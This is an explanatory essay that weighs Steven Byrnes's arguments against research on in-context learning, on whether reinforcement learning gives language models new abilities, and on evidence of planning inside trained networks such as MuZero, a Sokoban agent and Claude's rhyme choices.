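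Byrnes seems to overstate the claim about single passes. A pass can produce a useful token without making sense of eigenvectors. It might only replace one unfamiliar word with its definition, and the next pass could start from there. It is much less certain that the model could ever compress the results enough to reason with them fluently, as a mathematician does after months of study.

In one simple setting, transformers can infer the meanings of arbitrary symbols from context. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained them on arithmetic puzzles in which each symbol stood for something different in every sequence. The models could infer the meanings only from how the symbols combined, and they reached near-perfect accuracy. But they had already been trained extensively on this kind of puzzle, so only the meanings of the symbols were new, whereas in Byrnes's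 test the whole subject would be new.

### Algorithm distillation

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier DeepMind experiment similar to the Breakout example. The researchers first had an RL algorithm, the teacher, practise many tasks separately. They saved its observations, actions and rewards, from its first random attempts to its best play. They then trained a transformer, the student, to predict the teacher's next action from a stretch of this record that covered several attempts. Because the teacher improves over the record, the student can predict its actions accurately only by allowing for the improvement. Finally, they froze the student's weights and gave it a new task, with only its own attempts to learn from.

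In the Dark Room task, an agent has 20 moves to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid. It knows its position and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal. In a second task, it has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each can be on any of the 81 squares, which makes 6,561 possible combinations, and the student had trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. The teachers for both tasks learned by actor-critic RL. A third task used images of a water maze, and its teacher was a deep Q-network like the one in Byrnes's example.

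The frozen student improved from one attempt to the next in all these tasks, and it needed less experience to learn than its teacher did. It became nearly optimal only when its context covered two to four attempts. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a critique that Byrnes relies on, proposes a much simpler explanation. The Dark Room tasks differ only in the position of the goal, which doesn't move between attempts. The student can wander until an attempt ends with a reward, then return to the same spot in later attempts. This rule would produce the improvement without any general method of learning. It would also explain why training on expert play failed. Experts always reach the goal, so the transformer trained on their play never saw an unrewarded attempt and couldn't learn how to respond to one.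 The critique suggests testing whether a student trained on Dark Room could learn a very different task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

The rule about going back to the goal doesn't explain another of Laskin and colleagues' results, from a test in which the student chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown payoffs. Rewards were usually under odd-numbered options during training and even-numbered ones during testing, but the student still did nearly as well as its teacher. It seems to have learned to try the options and stay with one that paid, which is a very simple method of learning.

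Byrnes has a broader complaint, based on three papers in this field. Ordinary RL systems regularly discover strategies that nobody has shown them, but he saw no evidence that a student had ever surpassed what its teacher had shown it. He doesn't think it matters that students learn faster. Suppose you watch a friend take an hour and twenty tries to defeat an enemy in a video game, mostly because they have to find its weak point. You then defeat it in two tries because you learned how to beat that enemy by watching, without having learned how to learn.

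Laskin and colleagues' results suggest that how fast a student learns depends partly on how fast its teacher appears to improve in the training data. When they kept only every tenth attempt from a teacher's record, which made the teacher appear to learn faster, the student learned faster than the teacher had. But the experiment couldn't have shown a student discovering much that its teacher had missed, because the researchers trained each teacher until it reached the best policy, and the records already included excellent play. The teachers finished slightly ahead of the student.

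To test whether students learn how to learn, Byrnes proposes cutting off the records well before the teacher reaches its best. A student that had acquired the teacher's learning method should pass the highest level it had seen and keep improving, as the teacher would have done, while one that had only picked up the teacher's strategies should level off. A commenter cited a graph in a later paper as showing a student passing its teacher, but came to agree that the student had probably trained on many more of the teacher's attempts than the 31 the graph covered.

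Nobody appears to have published this test exactly as Byrnes describes it. Another of his readers ran a similar experiment, small and informal, training a recurrent network to imitate a teacher on a task with several options of unknown value. The training records were 50 steps long, and the network kept learning successfully up to the 100th step, though the task involved very little to learn.

Other researchers have changed the teacher's records. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, calls the distribution of these records the critical design variable. It lists noise distillation, which creates an artificial record of improvement by adding less and less random noise to an existing policy's actions. Zisman and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and reported that students could score twice as high as the best policy in their training data. This result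 is a counterexample to the broadest form of Byrnes's complaint, but it is little evidence about whether a model can imitate millions of weight changes.

Two papers try to overcome the teacher's faults. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) observes that earlier students copied their teachers' inefficiencies, including updates that the RL algorithm deliberately keeps small. It also trains the student to predict how its environment will respond and to plan with those predictions. The predictions don't inherit the teacher's inefficiencies, because the environment's behavior doesn't depend on the teacher's skill. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, replaced imitation with an RL objective, which significantly improved the students, especially when the data came from poor teachers. This supports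 Byrnes's doubts about imitation and gives some support to the commenter who thought RL could teach a frozen model to learn.

Context length is another obstacle, because a student loses whatever drops out of its window. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) explains that this leads to inconsistent or poor decisions when something from much earlier matters. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) uses Mamba, a network design that can handle longer records by carrying a running summary forward. Byrnes examined four of that paper's learning curves and found that no student did better than it had seen its teacher do. He grants that a recurrent network with a billion activations could in principle imitate the changing weights of another network, but he strongly doubts that training would ever find such a solution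 and thinks the resulting network would be far too slow to run.

### Teaching models unfamiliar subjects

Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that language models already do some shallow learning, such as getting to know unfamiliar code, during programming tasks that take a person eight hours. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code, about a hundred years of reading day and night, might be able to do these tasks without learning anything new. To rule out that explanation for a model's success, researchers have to control what the model has read or test it on something newly invented that it can't have read.

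Nobody seems to have run the linear-algebra test itself, but two teams have taken the first approach. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens of elementary-school material, removing concepts, facts and vocabulary that American schools teach after fifth grade. They trained a model with 5 billion weights on this material and a similar model on unfiltered pages. When they asked the restricted model what Schrödinger's cat was, it answered "a cat with two faces".

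Li and colleagues then gave the restricted model examples of more advanced material in its context window. The examples helped it use what it already knew but gave it no abilities beyond the scope of its training. Enlarging the model from 0.6 billion to 5 billion weights also made essentially no difference to its performance on eighth-grade mathematics. Byrnes would have predicted these results. But the model received examples rather than textbooks that explained the ideas, and it was much smaller than the leading language models, which may be better at learning from context.

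In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text, all from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed models of this kind a few Python programs, then gave them new programming problems and allowed 100 attempts at each. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model was given a function that encoded text by shifting each letter five places through the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

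Models trained on the modern web did far better, but the historical models improved slowly and steadily with size, which is weak evidence that larger models might learn more from context. The old text includes some later material, since talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War. Talkie is also unsuitable for the linear-algebra test, because Cayley and Grassmann published their work long before 1931.

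Researchers can test larger models on invented subjects. For *CL-bench* (2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues asked experts to write 500 sets of unfamiliar material, such as the legal system of an imaginary country or the manual for a new product, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. Given the material, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was 11.8% on the hardest kind of task, which included working out a law from experimental data.

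A model can follow most of the material and still score badly. *From Context to Skills* (2026) explains that a CL-bench task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement, and the tasks have an average of 16.6 requirements each. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each requirement would solve only about 25% of such tasks. GPT-5.1 has also had several successors. The results show that frozen models can use some new information, which Byrnes doesn't deny, but not that they can learn a subject as unfamiliar as linear algebra would be in his test. Even an imaginary legal system has the kinds of laws and precedents that models have often read about.

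Some failures may have little to do with a model's ability to understand the material. Dou and colleagues found that models often failed to use what was in the context. Petty and colleagues (2026) describe "quiet quitting" on hard tasks specified only in the prompt. Better training might correct these habits while leaving the weights frozen during use.

*From Context to Skills* also offers a way to try out the notes Byrnes and the commenter disagreed about. One agent sets challenges based on unfamiliar material and another tries to solve them, and together they build up a short file of written skills. The method then adds this file to a frozen model's instructions. To test Byrnes's claim, researchers would need to check whether such notes keep helping as each new subject builds on the last. CL-bench tests this a little, since about half its tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. But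 no set of material has more than 12 tasks, so even the longest sequence is much shorter than a course in linear algebra.

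## Does reinforcement learning create abilities in language models?

The commenter who thought a frozen model might work out linear algebra from its own notes assumed that RL would teach the model how to do so. Byrnes expects much less from RL in today's language models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that there are only two practical ways for an AI to do impressive things. It can search for actions that achieve its goals, as RL agents and planning algorithms do, or it can imitate what a skilled person would do in the same situation. He thinks language models get almost all their abilities from this kind of imitation, while people get none of theirs from it.

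Byrnes points out that humans invented science and industry without examples to copy, using the same brains they had in Pleistocene Africa. This shows that human learning can go far beyond its examples. It is weaker evidence that RL is responsible, because nobody has established which of the brain's algorithms do the inventing. A commenter on the post argued that a perfect imitator of people would also invent things, since people do. Byrnes replied that language models can't imitate human learning itself.

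### How people and language models imitate

According to Byrnes, predicting text and producing it are the same thing for a base model. He thinks this explains why people say that a language model "hallucinates" when it makes up a book title. The invented title is the model's prediction of what the text it is processing contains.

According to Byrnes, people copy each other only when they have a motive. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he imagines seeing someone queue for a few minutes and get an ice cream. You learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but you join the queue only if you already like ice cream or care about fitting in. Byrnes traces both motives back to rewards.

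This claim is about how copying starts, not how much people learn from each other. A medical student may study because of past rewards and still get nearly all their medical knowledge from teachers and books. The student differs from a language model in how the copying happens, so comparing how much each has learned from other people can't reveal the difference.

### Counting each stage's contribution in bits

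Byrnes supports his claim about language models with what he calls a somewhat made-up example, in which someone asks a model for a difficult mathematical proof. The chance of a correct answer is 10⁻⁵⁰ when the weights are random, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after preference training and 30% after RLVR. He credits each stage according to how many "bits of optimization" it supplies, and one bit is a doubling of the chance:

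gain in bits = log₂(chance after ÷ chance before)

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Gain in bits | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
| Preference training | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

Pretraining's share comes to 95%, less than the 99% Byrnes states. The gap doesn't matter much, because his starting figure of 10⁻⁵⁰ is probably far too high. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing any particular token, so its chance of getting just eleven tokens right is already roughly 10⁻⁵⁰. Its chance of producing one exact wording of a 200-token proof would be about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰, which would raise pretraining's share to 99.7%. Many wordings would be acceptable, which would lower the share somewhat.

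But if a longer proof increases pretraining's share, the measure partly counts something other than mathematical ability. Most of the bits account for the change from random characters to readable English, and the model would need nearly all of them even to write a fluent but wrong proof. If the comparison started instead from a fluent writer with no mathematical training, whose chance of a correct proof was one in a million, pretraining would supply about 10 bits and the later stages 8.2, or 45% of the total.

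Measuring in bits also leaves out how useful the model is. In the example, a correct proof takes about 1,000 attempts on average after pretraining, and about three after RLVR. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts is useless to someone who cannot check proofs, so nearly all of the model's usefulness to that person comes from the last eight bits.

Byrnes's second argument doesn't depend on these figures. Preference training uses far less computing power than pretraining, and developers often penalise the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. RLVR uses more than preference training, but as he understands it, most of that computing power goes into generating answers and relatively little into changing the weights. He therefore thinks of both methods as favouring some patterns from pretraining over others.

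Whether he is right about that matters more than the exact percentage. If RL can only favour existing patterns, then RLVR in his example can add at most 1.7 bits, the gain from 30% to 100%, and it can't help with problems that the pretrained model never solves. These limits don't apply if RL can build new patterns. In 2025, Byrnes cited *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) for actual numbers on this question, though he wasn't sure how much to trust them. By 2026 he was citing three papers that play down the role of RLVR.

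### How RLVR changes a model

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the standard one for improving reasoning in language models. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program marks each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

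score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. If only one answer is correct, it scores +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect.

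If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 30% chance of success on each answer will get at least one of the eight right 94% of the time. With a 1% chance, that falls to 8%, and with a 0.1% chance, to 0.8%. RLVR therefore depends on pretraining, without which it would have practically no successes to reinforce.

Unlike PPO, GRPO has no learned critic and instead compares each answer's reward with the group's average. That average is available only after the model has finished all its answers, so it can't be used to judge halfway through a proof whether the approach is promising. Byrnes's actor-critic criterion requires a component that can make this kind of judgment partway through. A network trained with GRPO might still develop internal signals that work like a critic, and researchers can look for them by examining its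 activations.

### Where the rewards come from

An answer checker is exact, but it only works on problems whose answers a program can verify. A reward model can grade almost anything, including the tone of a letter, but it only estimates what human judges would prefer. Developers can also write down principles and have another language model judge answers against them, as in constitutional AI. That model can apply a rule such as "be honest" because it has already learned from human text what honesty means.

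The brain's inborn rewards can't rely on language in that way, and Byrnes expects programmers to have the same difficulty with a brain-like AGI, whose reward function they would write in code. A language model's rewards can therefore cover more subjects from the start. However, they normally stop when training ends, while a person's continue for life.

Language models meet the weak reading of the reward criterion, since something outside the main network scores their behaviour during training. They fail the strong reading because they would keep the abilities they got from pretraining even if the reward were always zero. Every answer in every GRPO group would then score zero, so the training would not change the weights.

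### Could the base model already do it?

One way to look for new abilities is to give the base model many more attempts. A model's pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average single-attempt success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the RL-trained model will solve only A.

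Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. They compared base models with RL-trained versions of the same models, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. For programming and images, the starting models had also been through instruction tuning. The RL-trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

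With that many attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and for five of six in the AIME. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

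They also tested distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the written reasoning of a stronger model. A distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Distillation is a form of imitation, so in these experiments imitation extended what the model could do and RL did not, as Byrnes would expect.

Karan and Du asked whether a base model could match RL without any training, if it chose its answers differently. A model usually picks one token at a time, which can lead it into an opening that has many mediocre continuations. Their method, power sampling, favours whole answers that the model considers likely. If *p* is the probability of a complete answer, the method aims to choose that answer in proportion to *p* raised to a power, α:

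chance of choosing an answer ∝ p^α

For example, one opening might lead to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another to three answers with a probability of 20% each. An ordinary model chooses the second opening 60% of the time. With α = 2, the first opening has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second has 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the method chooses the first more often. Sharpening only the choice of opening would give them weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, making the second even more likely than in the ordinary model.

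Nobody can compute these weights for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated them. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides which version to keep by comparing their probabilities, without checking whether either answer is correct. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% normally, 74.8% with power sampling (α = 4) and 78.5% after GRPO. The method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as normal use. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

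Power sampling beat RL on some tests, but one of the RL-trained models was a weak baseline because GRPO had lowered Phi-3.5-mini's score on a programming test from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling also has trouble with harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, whose score RL had raised from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling gave no consistent gain, and on these long answers it more often ended in repetition or without a final answer. Favouring likely answers therefore accounts for much of what RL does on moderately difficult problems, but much less of it on harder ones.

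### A few decisions at the right time

A third group, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), looked inside the models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the sentences in each model's written reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step. For each type, they trained a list of numbers that produces that type of reasoning when added to the base model's activations. As the base model wrote answers, they used the trained model's activations to choose which type of reasoning to trigger wherever the two models predicted different next tokens.

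With models trained purely by RL, these hybrids closed an average of about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models, while the researchers altered only 5 to 12% of the tokens. With distilled models, the hybrids closed 11% of the gap. Adding random numbers of the same size made the hybrids worse than the base model, so the gains depended on the particular types of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that RL mostly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, whereas distillation also teaches it new ones.

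The result was weaker than average for larger models. On the two harder sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids with 7 and 32 billion weights closed between 49% and 60% of the gap. The researchers can't say whether the rest of the gap reflects new methods or imperfect steering, and their low figure for distilled models has the same uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues had a base model write each answer, but whenever its most likely next token differed from the RL-trained model's, they used the RL-trained model's token. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from RL. The RL-trained model began its answers with "Alright", and just making the base model begin with that word recovered 35% of the improvement. When they instead used the base model's most likely token at the same points, most of the later benefit disappeared.

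These results fit Byrnes's description of RL as a choice among existing patterns. But they don't show that RL contributes little, because both hybrids relied on the RL-trained model for the important decisions. Similarly, a chess beginner who got a grandmaster's advice on two moves in every game might win far more often, even though those moves were already legal for the beginner. Knowing when to abandon an approach is a large part of being good at mathematics. If a model learns this through RL, it has gained a skill, even if RL adds nothing to the list of things the model can do.

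### Looking for new strategies

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known candidate for a model that learned to reason through RL. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained it directly from a base model, without first showing it worked examples. Many researchers took the result as evidence that RL alone could produce habits such as reflecting on an answer and revising it. R1-Zero skipped instruction tuning but not pretraining, and human text contains many examples of people changing their minds. Yue and colleagues also found reflection in the correct answers of base models.

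To find out where a strategy comes from, researchers need to control which strategies a model has seen. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) came close to this with Qwen2.5-1.5B and an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic, in which arbitrary symbols replace the numbers. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several steps, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. A solver can work forwards or backwards through the steps, and each method suits one type of problem.

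Researchers taught separate copies of a language model to work forwards, to work backwards, or to use either method at random. All three copies got about 80% of short problems right. The researchers then trained them on longer problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm. The forwards-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only copy at about 50%, but the copy taught both methods passed 95% because it learned which method suited which problem. RL also made the models more accurate at methods they already used, but it never produced a method that the researchers had not taught.

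When they changed the mix of problems, the share of answers that worked forwards changed to match. They suggest that reasoning models might similarly have come to backtrack more often because their RL training included problems where backtracking helped. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, also found little sign of new strategies. RL improved performance on the skills it trained, but accuracy stayed near zero in most cases that required a qualitatively different approach.

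### Combining old skills

The evidence that RL creates new abilities is better when a task combines skills that a model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, f and g, without showing them the combination f(g(x)). The models then learned through RL to combine the functions, and they could use what they had learned in new settings.

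Qu ran a similar experiment with two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the leading digit to the end, and the second adds 3 to the leading digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, the first operation turns 58213 into 82135, and the second turns that into 12135. Each test problem required two to four operations and used both kinds. The table shows pass@1 before and after the same amount of RL.

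| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations and 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both operations and 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

All three models could perform both operations almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned from RL to combine them without seeing any combined examples. Before RL, Gemma had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. However, Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems in the same number of attempts, and these few successes were apparently enough for RL to build on. If Gemma solved each of those six once, its success rate was about 0.005%, and RL supplied roughly 13 bits, more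 than all the later training in Byrnes's example.

A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so in a literal sense RL never produces anything that the base model couldn't. Qu therefore argues that whether RL creates abilities depends on what the base model can do and how many attempts the training allows. If the model already succeeds fairly often, RL mostly makes it more reliable. If it has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them, RL can produce a large improvement, as long as it finds a few successes. If it lacks one of the skills, RL usually fails.

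Other experiments also show how much RL depends on those early successes. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four text operations in a row. RL alone never reached 3% accuracy, but after supervised training on combined operations had brought accuracy to about 40%, RL raised it to about 50% with half as much training. Similarly, in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), different models learned to combine skills through RL once supervised training had taught them each skill. Practising the skills separately is often not enough. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), RL on single insertions and deletions in data structures gave little or no help with tasks that mixed the two, whereas RL on the mixed tasks improved both.

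Models trained with RL on combined problems can improve on larger combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems improved performance on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after RL on ordinary problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied the Countdown game, where a player has to reach a target with a given set of numbers. For example, 3, 5 and 7 make 36 as (5 + 7) × 3. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. Park and colleagues point out that pass@k alone would not have revealed this.

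A combination of old skills can still be a new ability, just as a mathematical proof can be new when mathematicians already accept each of its steps. A fairer objection than the reuse of old skills is that these combinations are short. Qu's longest had four operations and the chains in *Composition-RL* had three problems, whereas a new branch of mathematics needs thousands of steps and often new concepts. On the weak reading of the imitation criterion, though, RL needs to give a model only some abilities that it didn't have after imitative learning, and it has done so at any realistic number of attempts.

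### RL at a larger scale

Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs. Zhang and colleagues' RL-trained model came from step 460 of its training, and the models Qu trained had fewer than 2 billion weights. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would let a model surpass its base model, and suggested that better exploration, or tasks with many rounds of action and feedback, might help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL with a curriculum can already do this. Qu cites Bansal and colleagues, who applied RL to models partway through pretraining and found that the models did better both with one attempt and with many.

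Leading developers now use far more RL than these researchers did. xAI's chart from the July 2025 launch of Grok 4 showed RL using roughly as much computing power as pretraining, compared with about 5% for DeepSeek R1. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post objected that studies from before this growth may soon become irrelevant. The objection is reasonable, and Byrnes had already said that his rule of thumb might fail if RLVR grew large enough.

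RL could, however, use half of the computing power used to train a model and still supply much less than half of what the model learns. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, even if the answer is 8,000 tokens long, while pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token. The developer of a leading model could measure RL's contribution by comparing versions from before and after RL on problems that people wrote after the training data ended, with thousands of attempts for each version. Even if RL supplied most of the model's mathematical ability, the strong reading of the criterion would still exclude the model because its training began with imitation.

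## Planning, world models and value signals inside trained networks

The strong reading of the criterion on model-based RL doesn't depend on how training begins, so even a language model first trained by imitation could meet it. The network would need a learned world model to predict results and a learned critic to judge them, and both would have to affect what it does. Programmers sometimes write separate components for these jobs, but if a network can also learn to do them without such components, we can't tell from its code whether it is model-based.

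### MuZero's separate parts

DeepMind's MuZero is the clearest case of a system whose programmers built the parts. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three learned functions. The representation function converts what the program has observed, such as a Go board, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value, which serves as MuZero's critic.

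Before each move, MuZero searches a tree of possible futures, running 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation has three steps.

The first step is selection. Starting from the current state, MuZero follows branches that are already in the tree, always taking the action with the highest score:

score = average value + 1.25 × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this action)

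P is the probability the policy assigns to the action, and the factor of 1.25 rises very slightly as visits accumulate. Suppose MuZero has tried move A 80 times, with an average value of 0.6 and a P of 0.6, and move B 20 times, with an average value of 0.5 and a P of 0.4. Their scores are 0.69 and 0.74, so MuZero tries move B again, although its average value is lower so far.

The second step, expansion, begins when the simulation reaches an action that MuZero hasn't tried. The dynamics function predicts what the action would lead to, and the prediction function supplies a policy and a value for the new state.

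The third step, backup, carries the result back to the start. Suppose a simulation follows two actions with predicted rewards of 0 and 1, and ends in a state with a value of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the path is worth

0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × 5 = 4.95

If four earlier simulations of the same first action averaged 3.95, the new average is 4.15. After the last simulation, MuZero is most likely to choose the move it has visited most. Training then adjusts all three functions together to bring the policy closer to the search's choices and the predicted values and rewards closer to what happened.

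MuZero never receives the rules of the game. Its hidden state has to support good predictions of policy, value and reward, but it doesn't have to describe the board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which had the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. When the researchers replaced its training method with a model-free one and removed the search, the altered system learned the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

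During training, MuZero's network absorbed some of the benefit of searching. In Atari games, the fully trained system played well with a single simulation, which means it was following its policy without looking ahead. Even in MuZero, then, planning and habit aren't sharply separated, and people in the two-step task also used a mixture of the two.

A language model has none of these separate parts. In ordinary use, no program builds a tree of possible continuations or calculates what each is worth. GRPO has no critic, and a model trained with PPO normally generates text without the critic after training. This makes a language model look model-free, but the code shows only which functions the programmers separated.

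### A Sokoban player that learned to plan

After model-free training, Wang and colleagues' network made choices like a planner's in the two-step game, but we can't tell from choices alone how a network arrived at them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a different model-free agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. It is a three-layer recurrent network that runs three rounds of computation before each move, and it has no built-in component for predicting the effects of its moves.

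Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Earlier researchers had found that agents of this type play better when given extra time to compute. Planning would produce this improvement, but so might a complicated set of rules of thumb.

The researchers therefore trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network must already have computed much of the answer.

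When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, the arrows matched its later actions more closely.

The researchers also changed the agent's plans. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction to those at the start of the long one. Adding these patterns in the last layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of cases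 and push the box along the long route in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random patterns of similar size.

This is strong evidence that the agent's internal routes guide its behaviour. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the agent seemed to abandon a bad route. The network's layout made the plans easier to find, since each position in its activations corresponds to a square on the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and a second type of network, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment. Still, a network can learn at least part of the planning that MuZero's programmers built in.

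### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models provide similar evidence when they write poetry. Anthropic traced how its model Claude completed a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. The first line ended in "grab it", and Claude wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that Claude would write word by word, with little planning until it needed a rhyme.

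Researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by identifying features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable ideas. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they suppressed a feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended in "jaguar".

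The planned word also affected the words before it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude changed the wording before the rhyme to suit "habit". In a further test on 25 poems, they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time, often restructuring the whole line to fit it. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green".

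Finding a rhyme in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, in which researchers replace the activations at one position with those from a run heading for a different rhyme. If the ending changes to match, the model was using the information at that position.

*What's the plan?* (2026) also divides planning into two stages: forward planning, in which the model represents its target early, and backward planning, in which it chooses words that lead to the target. For example, a model that is going to answer "elephant" first writes "an". The study reports evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, and steering their activations altered both stages.

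*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found less evidence of the backward stage in the Qwen-3 models. Steering changed the rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion weights. But when the researchers removed the steering and had the same model continue from the words it had written before the new rhyme, it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words had done little to prepare for the new one. The researchers note that their choice of examples inflated this figure. Claude's rebuilt lines suggest that some models prepare better, but how far ahead a model prepares seems to vary.

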